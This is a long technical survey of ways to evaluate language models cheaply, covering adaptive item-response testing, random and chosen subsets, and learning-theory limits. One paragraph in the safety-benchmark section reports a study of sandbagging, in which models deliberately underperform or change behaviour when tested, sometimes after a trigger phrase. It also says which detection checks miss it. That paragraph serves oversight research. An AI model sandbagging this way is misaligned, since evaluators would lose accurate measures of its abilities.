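Researchers have tried adaptive ability tests on hundreds of language models, and most report needing at least 80% fewer items than the full benchmark. These reductions are hard to compare because some tests are meant to reproduce the full benchmark's ability estimate, while others are meant to reproduce the model's accuracy (its percentage of correct answers) or rank. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Li and colleagues found two models with accuracies of 71.3% and 71.4% that ranked 270th and 2,612th by estimated ability, so no short test could agree with both measures for these two models.

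A large saving may also not be due to adaptive selection, since a random sample of 100 questions from HellaSwag's bank of 5,600 uses 98% fewer items too. A fairer baseline is a random sample about as long as the adaptive test, preferably scored with the same item response model, because that scoring can improve an estimate even when the items are random.

### Testing a model while it is still in training

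Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, uses the two-parameter model and always gives the most informative item. They tested it on models in pretraining, the long first stage of training, when developers measure progress repeatedly. The items came from six benchmarks, including HellaSwag, GSM8K and MMLU (questions on 57 academic and professional subjects). They calibrated each benchmark separately on 102 models, then tested 467 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of six other models.

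Adaptive testing suits a model in training because the model's ability changes so much. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a steady rise in ability, the most informative HellaSwag items were very easy at the start of the run and very difficult at the end. They saw the same shift in the real training of OLMo1-7B, a small open model. Every checkpoint received the same first item. The earliest checkpoints got it wrong and received an easier one next, while later checkpoints got it right and received a harder one. Reaching a given standard error took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway.

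They mainly tried to predict a model's rank on a different benchmark that measures a similar ability, such as using results on HellaSwag to predict its rank by accuracy on WinoGrande. They also measured how much the results fluctuated during training, by adding up all the rises and falls between checkpoints and dividing by the net change over the run. A curve that climbs steadily has a fluctuation of about 1. If its rises and falls add up to six points for every point of net progress, the fluctuation is about 6.

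| Measure | Items | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Adaptive items, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, the full method reduced the rank error by 8.2 places, of which 6.3 came from scoring by ability and 1.9 from adaptive selection. It also reduced fluctuation by 13.7 points, of which 11.7 came from selection. Selection is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to know whether recent training helped. In the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items showed no clear trend, while the adaptive estimate kept rising.

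The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. For accuracy on random items, the rank error rose from 15.2 with 50 items to 16.9 with 100. The fluctuation measure is also unreliable when a model's score barely changes over the run, because it divides by a number close to zero. This may be why accuracy on the full benchmarks had a fluctuation of 23.8, more than twice that of 500 random items. Hofmann and colleagues write that even 50 adaptive items outperform full-benchmark accuracy on every measure, but their rank error is only slightly lower, at 8.8 against 9.1.

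Adaptive selection also selected fewer mislabeled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 questions known to have a wrong answer key, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Many mislabeled questions have low discrimination, so the method rarely chooses them.

Hofmann and colleagues also tried a single ability scale for all six benchmarks, which gave a misleading result for the model Amber-6.7B. During training, the model's accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness with questions that invite common misconceptions. But its estimated ability on those questions rose, because the shared scale gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general upward trend.

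### Reproducing ability and reproducing accuracy

ATLAS, Li and colleagues' system, mainly aimed to reproduce the ability estimate from the whole item bank. For each benchmark, they set aside between 386 and 521 models for testing and calibrated on the others. In the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they write that ATLAS "matches" the whole-bank estimates on HellaSwag with 41 items. The match is loose, because the average error of 0.157 is enough to move an average model past about 6% of the others if abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

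Li and colleagues also used ATLAS to estimate accuracy. The table compares the two kinds of error on GSM8K and ARC, with accuracy errors in percentage points.

| Test | GSM8K items | Ability error | Accuracy error | ARC items | Ability error | Accuracy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 0.150 | 2.6 | 100 | 0.183 | 2.9 |
| ATLAS, target standard error 0.1 | 70 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 89 | 0.084 | 3.2 |
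| ATLAS, target standard error 0.3 | 31 | 0.173 | 4.2 | 30 | 0.117 | 3.4 |

ATLAS estimated ability better than the random sample did, with the same error on GSM8K from 30% fewer items and less than half the error on ARC. The random sample estimated accuracy with less error on both benchmarks, only partly because it used more items. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, 70 random GSM8K items would give an error of about 3.1 points, still below ATLAS's 3.9. On ARC, the two methods would have about the same error with equal numbers of items.

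The likely reason is how ATLAS estimates accuracy. An adaptive test mostly contains items that the model has an intermediate chance of passing, so Li and colleagues cannot just average its results. They combine them with a predicted chance of success on every other item in the bank. Suppose a model passes 40 of 70 GSM8K items (57%), and its predicted average on the remaining 1,236 items is 70%. The estimated accuracy is 0.054 × 57% + 0.946 × 70%, or about 69%. Nearly all of this estimate comes from predictions, so any misfit between the item response model and the real results carries over into it. A random sample contains easy and hard items in roughly the same proportions as the bank, so prediction errors for different kinds of items are more likely to cancel out.

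The first version of the paper reports ability errors for all five benchmarks. ATLAS had a lower error than 100 random items on every one. The gap was largest on HellaSwag (0.154 with 39 items, compared with 0.231) and smallest on GSM8K (0.159 with 73 items, compared with 0.164). The exact margins are uncertain because the error for 100 random items on ARC was 0.147 in the first version and 0.183 in the later one.

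Adaptive selection saves few queries when the item bank is small and the tester wants high precision. Li and colleagues also ran ATLAS on each MMLU subject separately. In computer security, ATLAS needed all 84 usable items for a target standard error of 0.1, but only about 30 for a target of 0.3.

The first version also reports that between 3.2% and 5.7% of the items had negative discrimination, meaning that stronger models were more likely to fail them. Li and colleagues attribute this to annotation errors and other flaws, such as a quirk in the wording of one WinoGrande item that weaker models could exploit. They argue that item response theory gives such items less weight, but this is only true when the discrimination is close to zero. The information formula squares the discrimination, so an item with a value of −2 would be rated as informative as one with +2. It is safer to remove these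 items before the test starts, as Balkır and colleagues do.

### A medical test calibrated on students

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national examination for medical undergraduates. Others had already estimated the item properties from the answers of more than 40,000 students, so calibration did not require hundreds of models. The questions are not public, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

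In a simulation of 3,600 test-takers with known abilities, run before any models were tested, the adaptive test needed an average of 58 items to reach a standard error of 0.316. A random test scored in the same way needed 89, so adaptive selection shortened the test by about 35%. Compared with the full bank, the adaptive test was 97.9% shorter and the random test 96.8% shorter. Almost all of the headline reduction therefore comes from accepting a standard error of 0.316, which takes only a small fraction of the bank to reach.

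Zheng and colleagues then gave 38 language models both the full bank and a separate adaptive test. The adaptive test used an average of 37 items and took 8 minutes, compared with almost 7 hours for the full bank. Its ability estimates had a correlation of 0.988 with the full-bank estimates and a root-mean-square error of 0.150, compared with 0.174 for random tests of the same length. This comparison probably understates the benefit of selecting items, because they averaged 100 random tests for each model, which removes most of the random noise. The error that remained in the random tests came mainly from underestimating the strongest models.

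The strongest models needed the longest tests. OpenAI's o1 had an estimated ability of 2.25, while the hardest question in the bank had a difficulty of only 1.44. The model received 73 questions, compared with 23 for models whose ability was close to the typical difficulty.

The adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This perfect agreement is suspicious because 17 of the 37 neighboring pairs had full-bank abilities within 0.03 of each other, far less than the adaptive test's typical error. The test should order such a pair correctly only slightly more than half the time, and if the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 17 right would be less than one in 10,000. The errors also change smoothly from one model to the next down the ranking. A mistake in compiling the results, such as sorting the two sets of estimates separately, would produce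 this pattern and inflate the correlation of 0.988, so the simulation is better evidence for the method.

Calibrating on students also assumes that questions that are difficult for students are difficult for language models. Zheng and colleagues checked the item response model's assumptions on the students' answers. They also found a correlation of 0.83 between 34 language models' adaptive scores and their results on open-ended medical questions. This suggests that the scores reflect medical knowledge in general, but not that each question is equally difficult for students and language models.

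### Ranking models with a stated confidence

Balkır and colleagues aimed to reproduce the ranking of models from a full evaluation. They used five datasets in which models summarize documents, translate, answer open-ended questions or find personal information in a text. Each output receives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. Some datasets have several scoring methods, so there are nine combinations of dataset and method in total. In each round, they calibrated on 17 models and ranked four others.

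Graded scores can make each item much more informative than pass/fail scores. If a model's expected score is 0.5, a pass/fail item can only return 0 or 1, while a graded score may reliably land between 0.4 and 0.6, so a single result reveals more about the model's ability. The statistical model represents this as higher discrimination. The average discrimination was 3.17, which makes a well-matched item about ten times as informative as a pass/fail item with a discrimination of 1.

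The adaptive ranker used an average of 87 items for each group of four models, or about 2% of a full evaluation. Balkır and colleagues measured agreement with the true ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the right order and −1 if every pair is in the wrong order. The adaptive ranker averaged 0.75, and random sampling with the same number of items averaged 0.62. Four models form six pairs, so the adaptive ranker put about 5.2 of the six in the right order on average, compared with 4.9 for random sampling. Random sampling did slightly better on two of the nine combinations, including the one with the lowest discrimination.

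Part of this modest gain comes from the adaptive ranker spending more of its budget on models that are cheap or hard to separate. When Balkır and colleagues gave every model the same highly discriminating items at the same cost, tau was 0.71, so choosing different items for each model added little on average.

The ranker's confidence in each comparison may be the more useful result. When it was at least 95% confident about which of two models was better, it was right 99% of the time. But it reported 51% of pairs as ties, while the full evaluation found ties in only 26%. With a budget of about 20 items per model, many comparisons are likely to remain undecided. Stopping early for clearly separated models used 32% fewer items than giving every model as many items as the most-tested one, and tau fell only from 0.78 to 0.75.

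Balkır and colleagues tested whether the calibration would work for unfamiliar models by calibrating on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranking one each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon. Tau was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for random sampling. This is encouraging, but the test used the same three models throughout.

### Predicting difficulty from the text of a question

All these methods need calibrated items, and each new item normally requires answers from many test-takers. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, instead trained a model to predict an item's difficulty from its text. They call this amortized calibration, because the cost of training the predictor is spread over all the items that use it. The procedure works as follows:

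1. A language model converts each question, together with information about its dataset, into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A second model converts these numbers into a difficulty.
3. During training, the second model adjusts its predictions to make the recorded answers of earlier models as probable as possible.
4. For a new question, the tester runs the first two steps and needs no answers at all.

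One study used data from five HELM collections, covering 172 language models and 217,268 questions in 22 datasets. It reports that predicted question difficulties performed about as well as those from ordinary calibration. It also reports that item response theory reduces the number of queries "to 53% on average and up to 86%", which presumably means a reduction of 53% on average and 86% at best.

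That is a smaller saving than in the other experiments, possibly because Truong and colleagues used the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination. An adaptive test can then match an item's difficulty to a language model's ability but cannot favor items that separate language models more sharply. They also tried statistical models with more item properties, but these did no better, probably because 172 language models are too few to estimate the additional properties.

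Truong and colleagues checked the Rasch model by hiding 20% of the answers and predicting which were correct. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The result was 0.83 when each language model had one ability for all 22 datasets, and 0.87 when it had a separate ability for each dataset. They found that much of this predictive power came from knowing which questions were difficult. The figures therefore give only limited evidence that the ability estimates are precise.

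Truong and colleagues think ability scales could be particularly useful in hospitals, which may have to test models on their own patient data because they cannot share it.

They also trained a language model to write new questions of a requested difficulty, for use when the bank has no suitable item. In the last stage of training, the generator received a penalty equal to the gap between the requested difficulty and the predictor's estimate. For example, a request for 1.5 and an estimate of 1.1 gave a penalty of 0.4. This trains the generator to write questions that the predictor rates at the requested difficulty, but the predictor may be wrong about unusual questions. The penalty also doesn't account for whether a question has a correct answer. A tester would still need to try at least some of the new questions on real models.

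### Adaptive tests of safety

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same methods to eight safety benchmarks, with 5,067 usable items and up to 192 language models. An item might be a harmful request that the model should refuse, a harmless request that it should answer, or a question that tests its truthfulness.

A single safety ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities (strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context) explained 77%. Models that did well on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalizes refusing harmless requests, tended to do badly on two of the main benchmarks of harmful requests. Averaging all eight scores would partly cancel out these opposite tendencies.

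Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on 75% of the models, tested the other 25%, and repeated this with 20 different splits. They mainly tried to predict each model's score on the full benchmark. The random tests were as long as the adaptive ones, and the researchers used the same procedure to predict the score from both, so any difference between the tests comes from the choice of items.

In a summary with the same title, they report that about ten adaptive items were enough for several individual benchmarks, with an error 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, ten adaptive items are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. The headline saving of 97% to 99% again comes mostly from the short test and less from how the items were selected. For the three broad abilities, they built fixed tests of 25 items each, together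 using less than 2% of the suite. The estimates from these tests were within about 0.05 standard deviations of the full-suite estimates.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) aimed to reproduce rankings instead of scores. Adaptive selection saved at least 80% of the evaluation cost on benchmarks where a rank correlation above 0.9 was possible. It saved up to 99.7% on AIR-Bench 2024, where a fixed subset saved up to 99.0%.

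Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested how reliable estimates of item properties are when the calibration group is small. They split the models into two halves, calibrated each half separately, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items had only 28% as much discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. A well-matched item with 28% of its expected discrimination provides only about 8% of the expected information. A correction that pulls extreme estimates toward more typical values raised the figures to 68% and 76%. Adaptive tests favor items with high estimated discrimination, so they will overstate their precision without this correction.

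The same calibration can help detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms or changes its behavior because it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious during a test, either on every item or only on some. They used person-fit checks on 196 HarmBench items, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models. The checks caught 90% of the runs in which a model changed its behavior only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which it did so only after a trigger phrase. They worked much less well when a model became more cautious on every item, because it looked like a normal model with a different ability. Comparing a new 40-item estimate with the model's earlier ability identified 84% of these cases.

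## The case for fixed tests and random samples

An adaptive test needs calibrated items, a statistical model that fits the system, and the result of each query before the next one can start. A random sample needs none of these, because the tester only has to pick items at random, give them to the system and report the percentage it passes.

All the items can also run at the same time. If an agent takes 20 minutes per task, 100 tasks take 33 hours one after another but 20 minutes in parallel. The tester knows the approximate cost in advance. At Claude Opus 5.5's average of $1.29 per task, 100 tasks from WebArena-Pro would cost about $129. An adaptive test that stops at a target precision is harder to budget for, because some systems need far more items than others.

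### How large the sampling error is

If a system passes a share p of a large suite, its score on n random items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, where the error is largest, 100 items give a standard error of 5 percentage points and 400 items give 2.5. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 10 points for 100 items. The mean absolute error, which most studies of short tests report, is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 4 points with 100 items.

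The standard error is smaller when the sample makes up a large share of the suite, because fewer results remain unknown. For a sample of n items from a suite of N, the tester multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). The table shows the corrected error at 50% accuracy for a suite the size of WebArena-Pro and one the size of MMLU.

| Random items | Standard error, suite of 300 | Standard error, suite of 14,000 |
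|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 150 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 225 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 0 | 2.9 |

These figures depend only on how the tester draws the items. They hold even if the suite measures five unrelated abilities or contains many near-duplicates, either of which could distort the results of an ability test. The estimate is also unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples equals the full score.

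This guarantee covers only the score on the suite. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, instead treats a suite's questions as a sample from an infinite pool, because evaluators usually care about the underlying skill. On that view, even a complete run of 300 tasks has a standard error of 2.9 points. Related questions make the score less precise. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the shared passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. Evaluators often overlook such problems, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

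Random behavior by the system also adds to the error, but repeating questions is an inefficient way to reduce it. In an example of Miller's, a model's chance of passing varies evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but asking twice as many questions once each does the same with half as many queries.

### Comparing systems item by item

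When two systems answer the same items, the tester can compare them on each item. Suppose both pass about half of 400 random items, so each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the systems received different items, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points. If they received the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 2.5 points. The tester would need 800 different items per system to match that. (Miller puts the reduction in variance at one third in an example with this correlation, but the example's own figures give one half.)

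Giving both systems the same items makes the comparison more precise, because an item that is hard for both lowers both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. Only items that one system passes and the other fails affect the difference. If, on a 400-item test, system A passes 56 items that B fails, and B passes 44 that A fails, A leads by 12 items, or 3 percentage points. The standard error is about √(56 + 44)/400, or 2.5 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

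In an adaptive test, two systems may answer mostly different items. The tester then has to compare their estimated abilities, and any error in the items' calibrated difficulty affects the comparison. Fixed items also make it easy to see which tasks a new version has stopped passing. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the item-by-item method to any number of systems, so a tester with six systems does not have to run 15 separate comparisons and risk a false positive in each.

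### Fixed subsets chosen from earlier results

A tester who has results from earlier models can try to choose a better fixed subset than a random one. In *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023), the starting point was that many pairs of questions are redundant, because models that are confident of the right answer to one tend to be confident of the right answer to the other. The method groups such questions into clusters and selects the most typical question in each, called an anchor point. Each anchor counts in proportion to the size of its cluster. If three anchors represent 500, 300 and 200 questions, and a model passes the first and third, its estimated score is 70%. (The actual method uses the model's confidence in the right answer instead of a simple pass or fail.)

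Vivek and colleagues used the results of ten models to choose anchor points on six language tasks, then ranked 77 other models. Averaged over subsets of 1 to 30 questions, Kendall's tau was 0.61 with anchor points and 0.53 with random questions. The advantage shrank as the subsets grew, and in large subsets anchor points could do worse than random selection. The method also consistently left out one small group of unusual questions, however many anchor points it chose, whereas repeated random samples would sometimes include questions from that group.

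In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) clustered items by their estimated properties in an item response model with several abilities. They then combined two estimates of the full score, a direct estimate from the chosen items alone and one that also used the model's predictions for all the other items. For a random sample, the weight on the direct estimate is b²/(SE² + b²), where b is the typical error of the model's predictions and SE is the standard error of the sample. If b is 3 points, this weight is 26% with 100 items (a standard error of 5) and 59% with 400 items (a standard error of 2.5), so the tester relies less on the model as results accumulate.

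With 100 chosen items per dataset, the average error was about 2 points. For MMLU, that meant running 100 questions instead of 14,000. Maia Polo and colleagues also tried choosing the items adaptively, which improved the estimates further but took more than five minutes of computation.

The next year, Alex Kipnis and colleagues' metabench combined items from several benchmarks. According to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), it divides the range of abilities into bands and picks the item with the most Fisher information for each band. A fixed test built this way has some items suited to weak models and some to strong ones, but each model still answers all of them.

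Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, asked when such subsets are better than random ones at identifying the stronger of two models. They used the results of 366 to 470 models on each of four benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method with ten items correctly ranked models 2 points apart more than 65% of the time. With 500 items, several methods, including random sampling, exceeded 90%. Testers often need about 250 items to rank models with similar scores reliably, and at that size random sampling is competitive with more elaborate methods. Chosen subsets are therefore most useful for quick, rough comparisons.

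### Choosing items on which earlier models disagree

Clustering selects items that represent the whole suite. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) argues that a tester should instead select items that different models answer differently. It scores each item by taking the highest probability that any earlier model gave each answer option and adding these up. If two models both give option A 90% and option B 10%, the total is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If the second model reverses those probabilities, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. DISCO selects the 100 items with the highest totals.

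Rubinstein and colleagues derive this approach from a closely related measure, the expected information gain of a single query when the hypotheses are the earlier models and all are equally likely. But DISCO calculates disagreement once, before the test, and gives every new model the same 100 items regardless of its answers. An adaptive tester would update the probabilities after each answer and look for items on which the earlier models most similar to the new one disagree.

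DISCO also changes how the tester calculates the score. It records the probability a model gives each answer option, compresses these probabilities into a short list of numbers, and predicts the full score with a random forest (a standard machine-learning method) trained on the earlier models. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, with 100 items on models released after those used in training.

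| Benchmark | Random items, plain average | Random items, predicted score | Most disputed items, predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.45 | 1.81 | 1.07 |
| HellaSwag | 2.85 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
| WinoGrande | 3.60 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| ARC | 2.61 | 1.72 | 1.47 |

Between 69% and 89% of the reduction comes from predicting the score, and the rest from choosing the items. Metabench had lower errors on HellaSwag (0.80) and ARC (1.14), but it used 450 and 150 items.

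These results depend on having many earlier models. On MMLU, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.987 with 382 earlier models and 0.787 with ten. Using the average score on randomly chosen items as the estimate gave 0.916. DISCO also needs the probability of each answer option, so it does not work for tasks such as translation or summarization.

### Benchmarking as feature selection and regression

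DISCO judges each item on its own, so it may choose several that distinguish between the same models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao avoid this by treating the task as the standard statistical problem of predicting one number (the full score) from a small set of features (the results on the chosen items).

The selection rule is called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). An item's relevance is its mutual information with the full score, which is how much a pass or fail on the item reduces uncertainty about that score across the earlier models. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the items already in the set. The procedure starts with the most relevant item, then repeatedly adds the item with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. For example, an item with relevance 0.2 and redundancy 0.1 has a ratio of 2, so it is chosen over an item with relevance 0.4 and redundancy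 0.4, which has a ratio of 1.

The tester predicts the score with ridge regression, which gives each item a weight and penalizes large weights. The penalty is necessary because the subset often has more items than there are earlier models. A quadratic version also gives weight to pairs of items, since passing both may indicate more than the two passes do separately.

Bowyer and colleagues compared this with random sampling, anchor points, tinyBenchmarks, metabench and several other methods, including a brute-force search that tried 10,000 random subsets and kept the best. The table shows results on seven benchmarks, using 30 earlier models and a tenth of each benchmark's items.

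| How the items were chosen | How the score was estimated | Average error (points) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Plain average | 2.80 | 0.770 |
| Anchor points | Weighted average | 3.77 | 0.744 |
| tinyBenchmarks | Weighted average and ability model | 1.85 | 0.796 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Quadratic regression | 1.86 | 0.800 |
| mRMR | Linear regression | 1.79 | 0.823 |
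| mRMR | Quadratic regression | 1.54 | 0.835 |

By the formula for finite suites, a random sample would need about 27% of the items to match the best result, which used 10%. This saving is useful if a public leaderboard already provides results for the 30 earlier models. A tester who had to run those models on the full suite would need to test about 180 new ones before the saving made up for those runs.

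Bowyer and colleagues conclude that much of the possible gain comes from prediction, because switching to quadratic regression greatly improved existing methods such as anchor points. Their selection rule then added a further gain. This fits the DISCO results for scores. For rankings, however, a plain average of the mRMR items did about as well as quadratic regression on those items (tau of 0.825 and 0.822), while a plain average of the brute-force items reached only 0.760. The likely reason is that mRMR favors items of medium difficulty, which separate models well but do not have the same average difficulty as the full suite. With mRMR items, the tester therefore needs regression to convert the result into a benchmark score, but not to rank the models.

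With only 15 earlier models, the method had larger errors than tinyBenchmarks. On graded scores for summaries, mRMR was not consistently better than the brute-force search. The method also assumes that new models resemble the earlier ones. When the earlier models came from the weaker half and the new ones from the top 30%, the average error of the best method in the table rose to 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for random sampling. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's comparison of eleven methods found a similar problem.

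For a new benchmark, a tester may have results from only a few models. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RepCore, a method that gets more information from each model by recording its internal state as it finishes answering each item. RepCore uses a small neural network to convert these states into a common form, averages them across models and then clusters the items. The tester needs access to the internals of the earlier models but not of the model being tested.

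With ten earlier models and 20 items from GSM8K, RepCore's average error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.0 for random sampling. Random sampling needed 30 items to reach 4.9. With 50 items, the gap narrowed, with errors of 3.2 points for RepCore and 3.7 for random sampling. Anchor points had a far larger error, 14.4 points. Ten pass-or-fail results per item are too few to show reliably which items belong together, so random selection is safer than clustering items by their results.

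### Wasted items, saturated suites and leaked answers

Advocates of adaptive testing object that a random sample wastes queries on items that are far too easy or too hard. For example, suppose a system is certain to pass 60% of a large suite and has an even chance on each of the other items, so its score is 80%. A random sample of 100 items gives a standard error of 4 points. A tester who knew which items were easy could assume passes on those and use all 100 queries on the rest, which would reduce the standard error to 2 points. Random sampling would need 400 items to match that.

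But the tester has to be right about the easy items. If the system fails a tenth of them, its true score is 74%, while the targeted test still estimates about 80% with a standard error of 2 points. The random sample estimates about 74% because it includes some of the supposedly easy items. A compromise is to sample both groups at random but take more of the difficult items, then weight the results by the size of each group. This keeps the estimate unbiased and still reduces the error if the tester's guesses about difficulty are good.

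A fixed suite also becomes less useful as systems approach a perfect score. If two systems score 97% and 98% and disagree on 3% of the items, the tester needs about 1,200 random items to get a standard error of half a percentage point on the difference. An adaptive test could start with the hardest items, but this helps only if the bank has items that are hard enough. Zheng and colleagues' medical question bank had no items that matched o1's ability, so the tester would have needed new questions with either approach.

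Subsets chosen from earlier models' results can saturate sooner than the full suite. Bowyer and colleagues warn that a model much stronger than those models may pass every item in the subset. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend regularly updating the chosen items using results from newer models. Each update makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, unless the tester keeps some items in common or runs the older models again.

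The objection about leaks is most serious for small published subsets. A developer who trains a model on 100 public items can give it a perfect score on them, although learning those answers alone would raise its score on a suite of 14,000 by at most 0.7 points. The tester can address this by drawing a new random sample for each round, keeping it secret until the round is over, and giving the same sample to every system. Adaptive tests are also exposed to leaks, because they tend to reuse the most informative items. If the whole suite is public, however, a developer can train on all of it, so the tester needs private items whichever method selects them.

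## How many queries adaptive selection can save

The savings in the experiments above depend on both which queries the testers chose and how they scored the responses. Learning theorists study the choice of queries by itself. They work out the fewest queries needed to reach a correct conclusion, both for a tester who fixes every query in advance and for one who chooses each query based on earlier responses.

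Adaptive choice can never raise this minimum, because a tester can ignore the responses. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an article on detecting AI-written text, makes the same point about an interrogator who can ask follow-up questions. Depending on the hypothesis class and the available queries, adaptive choice can cut the minimum from a million queries to 20 or save nothing.

### The lower limit for yes/no responses

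*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) draws an adaptive strategy as a tree with the first query at the root. A failure leads left to one follow-up query, and a pass leads right to another. A tree t queries deep has at most 2^t endpoints. If two hypotheses lead to the same endpoint, they predict the same response to every query on the way, so the tester cannot tell them apart. Identifying one of N hypotheses therefore takes at least log₂ N pass/fail queries in the worst case, which is 10 for a thousand hypotheses and 20 for a million.

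The average number of queries has a similar lower limit, the entropy of the tester's initial probabilities. In the earlier ladder example with four likely levels, this limit is 3.04 queries, so the average of 3.2 was close to the best possible.

A tester reaches the log₂ N limit by repeated halving, which requires that some query split the surviving hypotheses evenly at every stage. A strict ladder of difficulty always has such a query, so a ladder of 1,000 tasks takes 10 queries.

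### One hidden failure

Now suppose an agent fails exactly one of 100 tasks, and the tester wants to know which. There are 100 hypotheses, so the limit is seven queries. But only one hypothesis predicts a failure on any given task, so each pass eliminates just one hypothesis. In the worst case, the tester sees 99 passes and concludes that the agent must fail the last task.

| Hypothesis class for 100 tasks | Hypotheses | log₂ limit | Adaptive test, worst case | Fixed list |
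|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ladder | 101 | 7 | 7 | 100 |
| Exactly one failure | 100 | 7 | 99 | 99 |
| Any pattern | 2^100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the agent fails exactly one of 100 tasks, and each task is equally likely to be that one, an adaptive tester finds it after about 50 queries on average. The tester saves queries only by stopping early, since any order of tasks works equally well. If the agent might not fail any task, confirming a perfect record takes all 100 queries.

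The result depends on what the tester wants to know. The agent scores 99% under every hypothesis in this class, so a tester who only needs the score can skip the test.

The saving also depends on which queries are possible. If one query could combine 50 tasks and report only whether the agent passed them all, halving would work again and seven queries would be enough. The agent would still attempt 50 tasks, then 25, then 12 and so on, for a total of 99. The tester would therefore gain only if a combined query took much less work than running its tasks separately.

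Less artificial classes have the same problem. Suppose a system summarizes documents correctly unless their length falls within some narrow band, and the band covers 1% of documents. A pass outside the band barely narrows down where the band is, so the tester may need around 100 queries to hit it. After that, binary search locates each edge to within 0.01% of documents in about seven more queries. Adaptive selection therefore saves a lot of queries with a single threshold but hardly any with a band. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) credits Sanjoy Dasgupta with discovering in 2005 that worst-case savings vary this widely. According to Hanneke and Yang, most classes of interest in learning theory seem to behave like the band.

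Hanneke and Yang measure this difficulty by the star number, which is the size of the largest set of items for which the class contains one central hypothesis and, for each item, another hypothesis that disagrees with the central one on that item and no other in the set. The star number is 2 for a threshold, because moving the threshold slightly can change only the nearest item on either side. It is 99 for exactly one failure among 100 tasks, and it has no limit for bands. Hanneke and Yang prove that almost every measure of difficulty in the earlier literature equals the star number in the worst case, so hidden exceptions are the general obstacle to adaptive savings.

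Finding the right answer can take far fewer queries than confirming it. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, describes a result he obtained with Maria-Florina Balcan and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan for every class of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of items on which the class allows every combination of passes and failures). For any method that uses random queries, there is an adaptive method that eventually needs fewer queries to find a good hypothesis, whichever nontrivial hypothesis is true. However, the tester may not be able to tell when the adaptive method has succeeded. Testers usually need that confirmation to decide whether an agent is fit for a job, so the more pessimistic results are the relevant ones.

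### Splitting the hypotheses as evenly as possible

Finding the best strategy is computationally infeasible for large classes because the tester would have to compare entire trees. A practical substitute is generalized binary search, which always chooses the query that splits the remaining probability most evenly. When every hypothesis makes definite predictions, this is also the query with the highest expected information gain.

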